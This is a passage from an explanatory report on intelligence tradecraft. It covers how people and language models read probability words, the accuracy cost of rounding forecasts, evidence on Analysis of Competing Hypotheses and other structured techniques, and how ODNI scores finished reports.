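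The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, as a share of the whole span the two covered. Someone who read "very unlikely" (5–20%) as 1–15% had 10 points of overlap in a span of 19, or 53%. The average was 32% with words alone, 39% with the linked table, 40% with the hovering text and 66% with brackets. About half the people who could look up the ranges never did. Those who looked at least once averaged only 44% with the table and 49% with the hovering text.

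Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* that this measure is too harsh on precise readers. On NATO's scale, where "even chance" means 40–60%, a person who answers 45–55% scores only 50%. When they rescored Wintle and colleagues' data without that penalty, agreement rose in every group but was still highest with brackets.

Their own experiment added a condition with only numbers. They told 1,202 Americans and Canadians about 1,000 displaced civilians and gave them an analyst's forecast that half would survive, or that half would die. The forecast used "likely" or "unlikely", the same word with NATO's range, or the range alone. Participants who saw only words barely distinguished the two terms, and the median answer for both was close to 50%. About 37% of this group answered within a point of 50%, compared with 9% of those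 who saw words with numbers and 6% of those who saw only numbers. The "half" in the forecast may have influenced some answers, but it can't fully explain the difference because it appeared in every version.

The share of best estimates that fall inside the official range is a simpler measure that allows a comparison across the experiments. The climate figures come from another of Budescu's studies, as Wintle and colleagues report them.

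| Experiment | Words alone | Words, with a key available | Words and numbers | Numbers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu, climate reports | 21% | 19% | 30% | not tested |
| Wintle and colleagues, ICD 203 | 59% | 64% | 82% | not tested |
| Mandel and Irwin, NATO | not comparable | 40% | 69% | 69% |

The levels vary with the scale and the task, but in each experiment a key that readers had to consult helped much less than numbers in the sentence. None of the participants was a policymaker who reads intelligence every day, and such readers may learn the scale. But training does not fully solve the problem. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who learn set numbers for set phrases but still interpret the phrases differently when the context changes.

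In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, best estimates varied more for negative terms ("unlikely" and "very unlikely"), with a standard deviation of about 21 points, than for positive ones ("likely" and "very likely"), with about 13. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests that negative terms may also make readers doubt the evidence behind a forecast. If so, some readers mistake a statement of low likelihood for one of low confidence. ICD 203 keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences to prevent this confusion.

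Probability words may also suggest what to do, which is awkward for agencies that are supposed to leave recommendations out. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probability, while numbers conveyed probability more clearly than recommendations.

### What rounding costs

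Suppose that every reader knows the scale perfectly. An analyst who writes "likely" still throws away the difference between 56% and 79%. The loss shows up in the Brier score, the squared-error measure of forecasts. If the right probability is p and the reader acts on q, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

No forecaster can avoid the first term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second is the penalty for using the wrong number. If the right figure is 56% and the reader takes "likely" at its midpoint, 67.5%, the penalty is (0.675 − 0.56)² ≈ 0.013, on top of an unavoidable 0.246. Someone who reads a 95% forecast as 70%, much as Budescu's participants did, incurs a larger penalty of 0.0625.

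Friedman and colleagues measured how much rounding reduced the accuracy of real forecasts. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The volunteers gave percentages on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers moved each forecast to the midpoint of its band and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers each year.

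| Forecasts rounded to | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| three bands, as with confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| two bands, as with "we assess" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Rounding forecasts to ICD 203's bands loses little accuracy overall. The 0.7% loss is about 0.001 on an average score of 0.153, far less than the 0.013 in the example. Many of the forecasts were close to 0 or 100%, where the bands are narrow, and rounding sometimes moves a bad forecast nearer the truth. Superforecasters' percentage losses are very large partly because their initial error was so small. Even so, their median loss with ICD 203's bands was 1.7%, and an agency presumably wants to preserve the accuracy of its best analysts' judgments.

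The much larger losses in the last two rows are a good reason not to use "high confidence" or "we assess" in place of a probability. The comparison is limited because the volunteers never chose words themselves and forecast only 76 days ahead on average. Rounding might do less harm to forecasts several years out, where forecasters have less skill to begin with.

### The case against numbers

Dhami and Mandel (2021) report in *Words or numbers?* that nearly every intelligence organisation that set a policy on expressing probability after the Iraq war chose a standard list of words. The usual objection to numbers is that they suggest false precision. Friedman and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, asking how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. The National Intelligence Council argued in 2007 that exact figures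 would imply more rigour than it intended, and the British guidance makes much the same point.

If experts on world politics tend to be overconfident, a vague scale might protect them from their own extreme forecasts. The tournament gives this some support. When Friedman and colleagues rounded ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates to seven equal bands, the median score improved slightly, though the average got worse. Rounding made forecasts less accurate across most of the scale. Forecasters with an hour's training in probability could make finer meaningful distinctions, while education and numeracy made little difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill. Lowenthal's question can therefore be answered empirically. The difference between 60% and 70% is informative if, over many forecasts, events given 70% happen more often than those given 60%.

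An analyst who cannot choose between 60% and 70% can give the range "60–70%", which reflects the analyst's uncertainty better than 65% and is more informative than "likely". In advice that the IPCC (2016) published, Budescu similarly proposed that climate reports print a default range beside each probability word and let authors narrow it when the evidence allows.

Readers can still misuse a figure by assuming that somebody calculated it, or by remembering "80%" and blaming the analyst when the event doesn't happen. Collins and Mandel found that using numbers instead of words helped a forecaster's credibility when a low-probability forecast proved inaccurate, hurt it when such a forecast proved accurate, and made no difference for high-probability forecasts. Managers therefore can't tell analysts that numbers will always protect their credibility or always hurt it.

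Some intelligence agencies have tried using numbers to state how likely an event is. In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency gave percentages for its judgments and letters for its confidence in the sources, then dropped the experiment. A Canadian intelligence unit had more success between 2004 and 2011, when its head, Alan Barnes, added figures such as "1/10" after verbal judgments. Analysts resisted at first because the figures looked scientific. According to Wintle and colleagues, Barnes reported that the analysts got used to the figures and paid more attention to their judgments.

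On this evidence, the directive should also require analysts to print the numerical range beside each probability word. It already assigns every word a range, so printing the range adds no new claim, and it prevents much of the misreading. Mandel and Irwin question whether the words are needed at all, since numbers alone worked as well in their experiment. The words may still be worth keeping if they make analysts more willing to accept the numbers.

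### How language models use the words

Language models learned these words from human writing and use them much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of 11 expressions, ten times per model, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models as a group ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave somewhat higher numbers, except for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which ICD 203 leaves off its list. The models put it at about 51%, compared with 37% for people, who also disagree widely about it.

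In a second test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number and asked for a matching phrase, then separately asked what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average, and most of the larger models stayed within about 8. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, the average error a model would get by always answering 50%. The test used phrases without context, so it measures how consistently a model uses the vocabulary but is weak evidence of how it would read a whole report. Petridis and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that models give the same word a higher number when they judge the statement it is attached to to be true, an effect much larger than in people.

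A model may understand "very likely" without reserving it for answers that are very likely to be right. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models answer test questions with expressions of uncertainty, then fitted a score to each phrase based on how well it predicted a correct answer. On science questions, GPT-4o's "very likely" scored 0.355, while the probability people attach to the phrase is 0.853. The scores are not success rates. "Likely" scored exactly zero, which surely doesn't mean that every answer using it was wrong.

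Duan and colleagues ranked GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems by how confident their wording sounds to people, and checked how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one. The ranking scored 0.41, where chance would give 0.5, so a reader who trusted the more confident wording would have done slightly worse than by guessing. GPT-4o is an old model, and the result may not hold for current ones. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to estimate a model's confidence and train it to use the phrase that people associate with that number. This makes the wording match the model's confidence, but if the model is 90% confident and right only 60% of the time, "very likely" will still mislead the reader.

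## Weighing alternatives, and whether structured techniques help

The corrected Norland memo briefly mentions its main alternative, that the ministry may have drafted the ban only as a precaution. The alternatives standard in ICD 203 often requires more, especially when a judgment is very uncertain, the subject is complex, or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. Under the standard, a report should discuss such things as how likely each alternative is, what it assumes, and what it would mean for the United States.

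The standard doesn't specify how analysts should find alternatives or choose between them. For that, agencies teach structured analytic techniques, set procedures that make an analyst's reasoning explicit so that others can check it. CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents them as a way to deal with complex events, incomplete and ambiguous information, and the limits of the human mind. Of these limits, agencies worry most about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to discount the rest.

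*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes three families of techniques. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments easier to inspect. In a key assumptions check, for example, analysts list and question whatever their case takes for granted. Contrarian techniques challenge the prevailing view. A devil's advocate argues against it, two teams build rival cases, or analysts imagine that a surprising event has occurred and work out how it could have happened. Imaginative techniques, such as brainstorming and alternative scenarios, look for possibilities that nobody has raised. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a diagnostic technique, and researchers have tested it far more than the others.

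### ACH step by step

ACH is the work of Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, collected articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* starts from how analysts usually work. They pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence fits, and stop if it does. The trouble is that much of the same evidence would fit other answers too. ACH makes the analyst compare all the answers at once, in eight steps:

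1. List the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently. For Norland, these could be a full export ban, partial limits such as a quota or tax, and no limits. A hypothesis stays on the list until there is evidence against it. Deception is the usual example, since an opponent who is good at it leaves little trace.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything that should have happened but hasn't.
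3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis. This shows the item's diagnosticity, or how well it separates the hypotheses. A high temperature, for instance, tells a doctor that a patient is ill but says little about which illness it is.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary and delete evidence that fits all of them. If Norland's trade minister publicly promised to keep exports flowing, the promise would probably go, because a minister might make it whatever the government planned.
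5. Work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Name future events that would show things taking a different course, such as Norland's trading firm cancelling its contracts.

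The Norland analyst can fill in the matrix by asking how probable each piece of evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. The figures below are invented, and a minus marks evidence with a probability under 0.5 as inconsistent with the hypothesis.

| Evidence | Full ban | Partial limits | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official reports a draft ban | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 (−) |
| Harvest 18% below average | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 (−) |
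| New export contracts | 0.2 (−) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Number of inconsistencies | 1 | 0 | 2 |

By this count, partial limits are the most likely outcome, a full ban comes next and no limits comes last.

### Why the count goes wrong

Before any of this evidence came in, suppose the analyst gave a full ban a 15% chance, partial limits 30% and no limits 55%. These starting figures are called priors. Bayes' rule combines them with the evidence:

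$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\prod_j P(E_j \mid H_i)}{\sum_k P(H_k)\prod_j P(E_j \mid H_k)}$$

Here each H is a hypothesis and each E an item of evidence. The rule is easier to follow with whole numbers. Imagine 1,000 situations like Norland's, of which 150 end in a ban, 300 in partial limits and 550 in no limits. If the three items are independent of each other under each hypothesis, all three turn up in 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 11.2% of the bans, which is about 17 cases. They also turn up in 15% of the partial limits (45 cases) and 4.2% of the cases with no limits (23). That makes 85 cases that look like Norland's, and the probabilities are

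| | Full ban | Partial limits | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| After the evidence | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Partial limits are still the most likely outcome, and the chance of some kind of restriction is 73%, which supports the memo's "likely". But no limits is now more likely than a full ban, the reverse of their order in the ACH.

The ranking reverses because of the analyst's starting probabilities, which ACH leaves out. The evidence alone favours a ban over no limits by 0.112 to 0.042, or about 2.7 to 1, so counting inconsistencies correctly shows which of the two the evidence supports. But the analyst began by thinking no limits 3.7 times as likely as a ban, and the evidence isn't strong enough to overcome that.

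Counting inconsistencies can also favour the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the probability of seeing the new contracts before a ban were 0.05 instead of 0.2. The ban would still have one inconsistency and no limits would still have two, but the evidence would now favour no limits by 3 to 2, even if both started out equally likely. Later versions of ACH let analysts mark an item as "highly inconsistent" and count it double, which here would only produce a tie.

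ACH also gives no weight to evidence that supports a hypothesis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, imagine one hypothesis that fits four items very well but conflicts strongly with a fifth, and another that barely relates to anything but conflicts mildly with one item. ACH ranks the second higher because its only conflict is mild. They suspect that ignoring supporting evidence comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes, but a single conflicting fact rarely rules out a claim about what Norland's government will do this year.

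Heuer anticipated part of this criticism. He calls the count only a rough ranking, suggests using probabilities in the cells where that helps, and warns, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." If the result looks wrong, the analyst should add whatever the matrix left out. A Norland analyst could add a row noting that the country has rarely banned exports, which would raise the ban's inconsistencies to two. The ban would then tie with the "no limits" hypothesis, which is still not the correct ranking.

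But the sixth step is good advice under either method. If the official made the story up and the analyst removes it, the probabilities under Bayes' rule are 51% for no limits, 40% for partial limits and 9% for a ban. A policymaker should know that one person's account changes the probabilities that much.

Bayes' rule can also go wrong here. The ministry probably drafted the ban because of the harvest, so treating the two items as independent counts some of the evidence twice. A matrix makes this mistake easy to miss. In an experiment reported in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), ACH users treated two perfectly correlated items as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

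### Fifty British analysts

The most informative test of ACH on working analysts was a single experiment at a British intelligence organisation, reported in two papers. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami analysed a questionnaire the participants filled in after the task, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel analysed the participants' written working in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (2019). A footnote in the 2019 paper confirms that both papers used the same 50 analysts.

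The analysts had been in the job for an average of 14 months. The researchers randomly chose half of them to receive a half-day of ACH training before the task, and told that half to use the technique. The rest had the training afterwards and could do the task however they liked.

In the task, a government has captured a man who belongs to one of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common 12 traits, such as having a job or using social media, were in each tribe. They also knew which of these traits the man had, and could assume the information was true because he had taken a truth serum. If the traits are treated as independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he comes from the second-largest tribe and a 31% chance for the largest.

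| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
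| Total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

The totals in the last column are smaller because they exclude analysts whose working or conclusion the researchers could not assess. "Average error" is the distance between an analyst's probabilities and those from Bayes' rule. Random numbers would have given an average error of 33 points.

The training changed how people worked. ACH users were much better at recognising which traits were useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the control group. Yet they were no better at identifying the right tribe, and both groups did only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing. In the control group, people who recognised the useful traits gave more accurate probabilities. This relationship almost disappeared among ACH users, which suggests that the technique helped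 them recognise useful evidence but did not help them use it.

The five-point increase in error with ACH could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about two points better with ACH to 11 points worse, so the experiment doesn't establish that ACH reduces accuracy. It does suggest that any benefit on this kind of task is small.

Only five of the 25 relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as ACH requires, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. A defender could object that hardly anyone used the technique properly, but those 19 were probably right to ignore the counting rule, given its flaws. How analysts actually work after training also matters to an agency that pays for it. Dhami and colleagues cite army intelligence officers who resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. Britain's defence handbook departs from ACH by telling analysts to score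 how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

A more serious limitation was that the task gave everyone the four hypotheses. ACH is supposed to stop analysts from overlooking the right answer, which nobody could do here. Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique that fails on such a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. Their argument is persuasive about the matrix, but much less so about the search for hypotheses that comes before it.

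### Other tests of ACH

Karvetski and Mandel used evidence closer to what analysts see. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence included a background check, which rated one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants, graded with the letters and numbers that military reports use. Each case was paired with another in which the labels were swapped, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers. Answers to the paired cases differed by 18 points on average without ACH and by 22 points with it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

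ACH did not help on any of the other measures of consistency either. In both groups, the probabilities participants gave the two possibilities added up to more than 100%, and participants changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. ACH users also gave evidence no better than a coin toss about 30% as much weight as perfectly reliable evidence.

Four other experiments fill out the picture:

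- Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested only 24 people. ACH reduced confirmation bias among those without intelligence experience but not among analysts, partly because the analysts showed less bias to begin with.
- Whitesmith (2019) used an intelligence scenario and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.
- Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) had mock analysts give probabilities before and after using ACH. The probabilities fitted together less well afterwards, and the users were no more accurate than a control group.
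- Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a criminal case. Students with ACH training were no more or less convinced of the suspect's guilt than those who had only read about cognitive bias, and only about a third of them reported using the matrix.

Including the British and Canadian studies, six experiments reported in seven articles provide nearly all the direct evidence on ACH. Mandel co-wrote the reports on three of the six, so it matters that the other three teams also found little benefit.

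Newer research has tested parts of ACH, including the layout of its matrix. In one study, 161 students and staff at a British university compared two hypotheses. Most of those who saw Heuer's layout, with hypotheses in columns, chose the answer that people reach by looking only at supporting evidence, as did most of those who read the evidence as ordinary text. Most of those who saw the hypotheses in rows chose the other answer. Putting hypotheses in rows may therefore reduce confirmation bias more than Heuer's layout does, though the study used a single problem with only two hypotheses.

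Analysts may not have the bias that ACH is meant to correct. In a study of 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% used only supporting evidence and 15% used only contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. The researchers then changed how credible the sources were, which should have changed participants' answers. It did for 98% of those who weighed both sides, 73% of those who used only supporting evidence and 33% of those who used only contrary evidence. The last group had only nine people, but the result does not support ACH's recommendation.

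### The wider family of techniques

Stephen Coulthart judged ACH much more favourably. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, the dissertation behind Coulthart's published review of 12 core techniques, draws on a random sample from more than 2,000 studies and reports moderate to strong evidence for three of the techniques: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Mandel and colleagues call the published review's verdict on ACH unwarranted, because the studies behind it were small, often lacked proper control groups and almost never measured accuracy.

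Their argument is stronger, partly because of what Coulthart found elsewhere in the same research. Weighting evidence appeared to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which weakens the case for ACH's central rule. Meeting face to face made groups less creative, which is a problem for in-person brainstorming. A small experiment with 21 graduate students supported both findings. The evidence on devil's advocacy is also mixed. Coulthart found that conflict tends to improve analysis, but Artner, Girven and Bruce cite studies in which a devil's advocate did not make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes left them more confident in their original view.

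In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, a third said they never used structured techniques. Use was significantly related to training and to believing that the techniques were worthwhile, but not to time pressure, even though analysts often tell interviewers that the techniques take too long.

Artner and colleagues looked for structured techniques in 63 finished intelligence reports: 29 CIA assessments and 14 National Intelligence Council products from July 2014, and 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency documents from 2013. Eighteen showed some use of a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. None of the examples they describe was ACH. Some analysts may have used it without mentioning it, but nearly all the CIA papers included a note on research methods.

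The reports that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. The reports that used techniques also generally separated assumptions from judgments better and argued more logically. But many scenario papers didn't explain where their scenarios came from or how a reader could tell which one was coming true.

This is decent evidence that reports using the techniques tend to have the qualities ICD 203 requires, but weak evidence that the techniques cause those qualities. The reviewers knew which reports had used a technique, and analysts may choose scenarios for subjects that already invite several answers. The best analysts may also be the most eager to use the techniques. Artner and colleagues describe the work as a pilot and did not assess whether the reports were accurate.

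An experiment with professional analysts found a much larger effect on reasoning. *Improving Analytic Reasoning via Crowdsourcing and Structured Analytic Techniques* (2020) describes an online platform where groups reason together and draft a report, using a new technique called Contending Analyses. The groups' reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher on quality of reasoning than those the analysts produced with their organisations' usual methods. If scores follow a normal curve, the average report from the platform would score higher than about 91% of the usual ones.

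The technique can't be credited with all of that, because analysts on the platform also had other people to point out gaps and suggest arguments, and the main comparison can't separate the effect of this help from the effect of the structure. The study also measured the quality of the reasoning, not whether the conclusions were more often right. In an experiment with American graduates recruited online, a flexible tool led to better reasoning than either a fixed sequence of steps or no help, which suggests that the kind of structure matters.

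### Correcting too far and adding noise

In 2018, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock raised two objections that apply to structured techniques in general, not just ACH.

One problem with structured techniques is that biases come in opposite pairs. A technique meant to make people less confident will help an overconfident analyst but make an underconfident one worse. The agencies seldom check which kind of analyst they have. Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, so adding doubt would have made those forecasts worse.

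Thinking about alternatives can distort probabilities in a similar way. When people split a possibility into parts, they tend to give the parts a higher total probability than the whole. The British analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to well over 100%, but their probabilities for "friendly" and "hostile", which each covered two of the tribes, added up to about 100%. In an earlier pair of experiments, students judged the chance of a terrorist attack, either as a whole or divided into attacks by al-Qaeda and attacks by others. On average, the parts added up to 2.4 times the whole. An analyst who lists five ways Norland's government might restrict exports may come to think restrictions more likely just because the list is long.

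Tetlock also found, in two experiments that Artner and colleagues describe, that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a standard handbook on the techniques, reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen. That is a fair defence of a planning exercise, but it is less convincing when a report attaches likelihoods to its scenarios, as ICD 203 encourages.

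The other objection is that structured techniques can add noise, meaning random variation in judgments. They break one large judgment into many small ones, and each is another chance to be inconsistent. The Norland matrix has nine cells and the British task had 48. If an analyst had a 10% chance of marking any given cell differently on another day, the chance of at least one change would be 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61% for Norland and over 99% for the British task. Many changes would not affect the ranking, but some would. If the Norland analyst decided that the trading firm might not know the government's plans, and marked the contracts as neutral for a ban, the ban would tie for first place.

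Breaking up a judgment can also reduce noise, if the small judgments are easier and their errors cancel out. Whether it does depends on how clearly the instructions define each small judgment. ACH never defines "consistent", which could mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, or that the two seem to go together. In the British experiment, only one of the 25 ACH users applied a scoring rule consistently across the evidence, compared with four of the nine control analysts whose scoring the researchers could check.

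Heuer and Pherson defend the techniques by arguing that one deserves some credit if it targets a known problem in human thinking and appears to deal with it. Managers in some regional offices told Artner and colleagues that they used the techniques widely on hard issues, with good results. Advocates also say that time spent on a technique early in a project saves time in editing and coordination later. In a 2009 lecture to the National Academies, Heuer argued that accuracy is a poor test of ACH because so much else affects accuracy, and that researchers should measure the quality of the analysis instead.

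The defenders' strongest argument is probably transparency. Colleagues can use a matrix to see which evidence drove a conclusion and where they disagree, and later reviewers have a record. But the record is useful only if it reflects how the analyst reached the conclusion. Nine of the 25 British analysts who used ACH reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix, so a reviewer who relied on the matrix would have misunderstood their reasoning.

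### What did improve accuracy

Mandel and colleagues got much larger improvements by correcting the British analysts' answers afterwards. They began by making each analyst's four probabilities add up to 100%, changing them as little as possible. Suppose someone gives Norland's three outcomes 30%, 60% and 40%, a total of 130%. Taking ten points off each gives the closest figures that add up to 100%, which are 20%, 50% and 30%.

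This correction alone cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and it almost eliminated the difference between the ACH group and the control group. The researchers then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which brought the error down to nine points, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from very small groups. Adding a second analyst helped, as did adding a third, but adding any one further person made no significant difference.

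These figures need context, because the same treatment also improves random numbers. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of about 13.5 points, slightly lower than the typical analyst's even after the correction. Someone who ignored all 12 traits and simply repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have had an error of 9.5 points, nearly as low as the average of 50 analysts. Neglecting those shares greatly increased error, and ACH users did so far more often.

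But averaging did more than pull extreme answers towards the middle. The person who repeated the population shares would have put the wrong tribe first. As groups of analysts grew, their averages ranked the four tribes more accurately, whereas averaging more random numbers did not improve the ranking. The individual answers therefore contained some real information that averaging brought out.

One refinement gives more weight to people whose original probabilities came closer to adding up. Earlier research had found this helpful, but with the British analysts it did slightly worse than a plain average. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* combines such weighting with asking people how likely one possibility is relative to another, which earlier work had found gave better probabilities than asking for them directly. An office could reasonably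 start with the plain average.

Agencies can also correct forecasts using an office's record. If events that an office gives a 70% chance happen 80% of the time, a reader should treat its next 70% as 80%. Mandel and Barnes found that shifting analysts' strategic forecasts closer to 0% or 100% removed much of their underconfidence. This works only if the office states its judgments as numbers, or as words with fixed probability ranges, and tracks their accuracy long enough to identify consistent errors.

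Some kinds of training help too. In another of Mandel's experiments, only 53% of intelligence analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable. After brief training in Bayes' rule with diagrams that count cases, much like the 1,000 imaginary Norlands, 83% did. Dhami and colleagues also cite a video game that reduced players' confirmation bias for at least two months, although less bias does not guarantee more accurate answers.

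None of these methods finds a hypothesis that everyone has missed, so agencies still have a use for brainstorming and for the first step of ACH. Two or three analysts could sensibly list the possibilities together, then separately assign probabilities that add up to 100%, starting from how often such things happen. The office would average the results. The average is slightly awkward to report because no single line of argument leads to it. If three analysts put the chance of partial limits at 40%, 55% and 65%, the drafter has to explain an average of 53%, which none of them gave. Telling the policymaker why the estimates differ would be more honest than inventing an argument for 53%, and would satisfy much of the alternatives standard.

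## Scoring a report, and whether raters agree

ICD 203 sets out what a report should contain but not how to score one. ODNI's reviewers score reports with the Rating Scale, which turns the nine tradecraft standards into scores. It is a rubric, a list of criteria with described levels of performance, much like those universities use to mark essays. The document is 26 pages long and does not appear to be public. ODNI last revised it in November 2015, and *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024) still cites that version.

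### How a review works

According to van Gelder, whose research group has studied the Rating Scale, it gives each standard a definition, brief instructions for choosing a level and about a page of further guidance. The levels are Poor (0), Fair (1), Good (2) and Excellent (3), except for the accuracy standard, which has three labels without numbers: Unclear, Conditioned and Unconditioned. These labels seem to describe how clearly the analyst worded a judgment and whether the judgment depends on stated conditions, so a rater could choose one without waiting to see whether the judgment proves correct.

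Two raters assess each report and agree on its scores, and a third checks their work. The raters also write comments explaining each standard's score and any allowance they made for the report's length, purpose or deadline. Riehle (2025) adds in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good* that the first two raters score the report separately before discussing it. Riehle, who spent over 30 years as a US counterintelligence analyst, also reports that ODNI leaves accuracy out of its regular grading because it is so hard to determine.

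ODNI chooses the reports at random and says it evaluates hundreds of them, from all the agencies. Each year it publishes some of the best as examples for other analysts.

The agencies also grade their own work. Every six months, the Defense Intelligence Agency draws a random sample of reports and gives each one to two analysts from a different division, who score it separately and then settle their differences. The agency releases only combined results, so no analyst receives a personal grade, and uses these results to decide what to emphasise in training. Such programmes depend heavily on who runs them. When Riehle took charge of counterintelligence analysis at the Department of Defense in 2011, the existing programme produced little usable data. Riehle rebuilt it on the Defense Intelligence Agency's model, but it did not last long after Riehle left.

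### Scoring the Norland paragraph

The hurried Norland paragraph predicted a ban on grain exports and claimed that a bad harvest left the government "no choice". Here is how a rater might score it on three standards, going by the wording of ICD 203:

| Standard | Score | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Poor (0) | "Reporting indicates" neither identifies nor describes a source |
| Relevance | Fair (1) | Mentions importing countries but does not name them or say how soon they would suffer |
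| Logic | Poor (0) | "No choice" does not follow from a bad harvest without figures for consumption and reserves |

Most raters would probably agree about the sources, but logic is harder to agree on. The paragraph opens with its main message, and a bad harvest is a real reason to restrict exports, so a rater in a hurry might rate its logic Fair or even Good.

The paragraph's worst fault is that it leaves out the new export contracts. A rater from another division may not know the contracts exist, and couldn't learn of them from the paragraph however carefully they read it. The fully referenced copy that British analysts must keep, which includes contrary evidence, would help here if raters had time to read it.

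### Turning the scores into one number

The Rating Scale includes no rule for combining the scores, and van Gelder does not know whether ODNI calculates totals. An agency may need only the separate scores. But managers like single numbers, and different ways of combining the scores can rank the same two reports in opposite orders.

Suppose report A gets 0 for logic and 3 on the other seven numbered standards, while report B gets 2 on all eight.

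| Method | Report A | Report B | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 21 of 24 | 16 of 24 | A |
| Multiply the scores | 0 | 256 of 6,561 | B |
| Require at least Fair for logic, then add | fails | 16 of 24 | B |

Adding up the scores makes every standard optional, so a report full of logical errors can make up for them with good sourcing and a good map. A modest extra weight on logic doesn't fix this. If logic counts *w* times as much as each other standard, report A still has 21 points and report B has 14 + 2*w*, so B scores higher only if *w* is more than 3.5. ODNI would also have to decide whether the same weights suit a crisis note and a long estimate.

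Multiplying the scores has the opposite fault. The corrected Norland memo had no chart because it did not need one, but a strict rater who gave it 0 for visual information would reduce its total score to 0.

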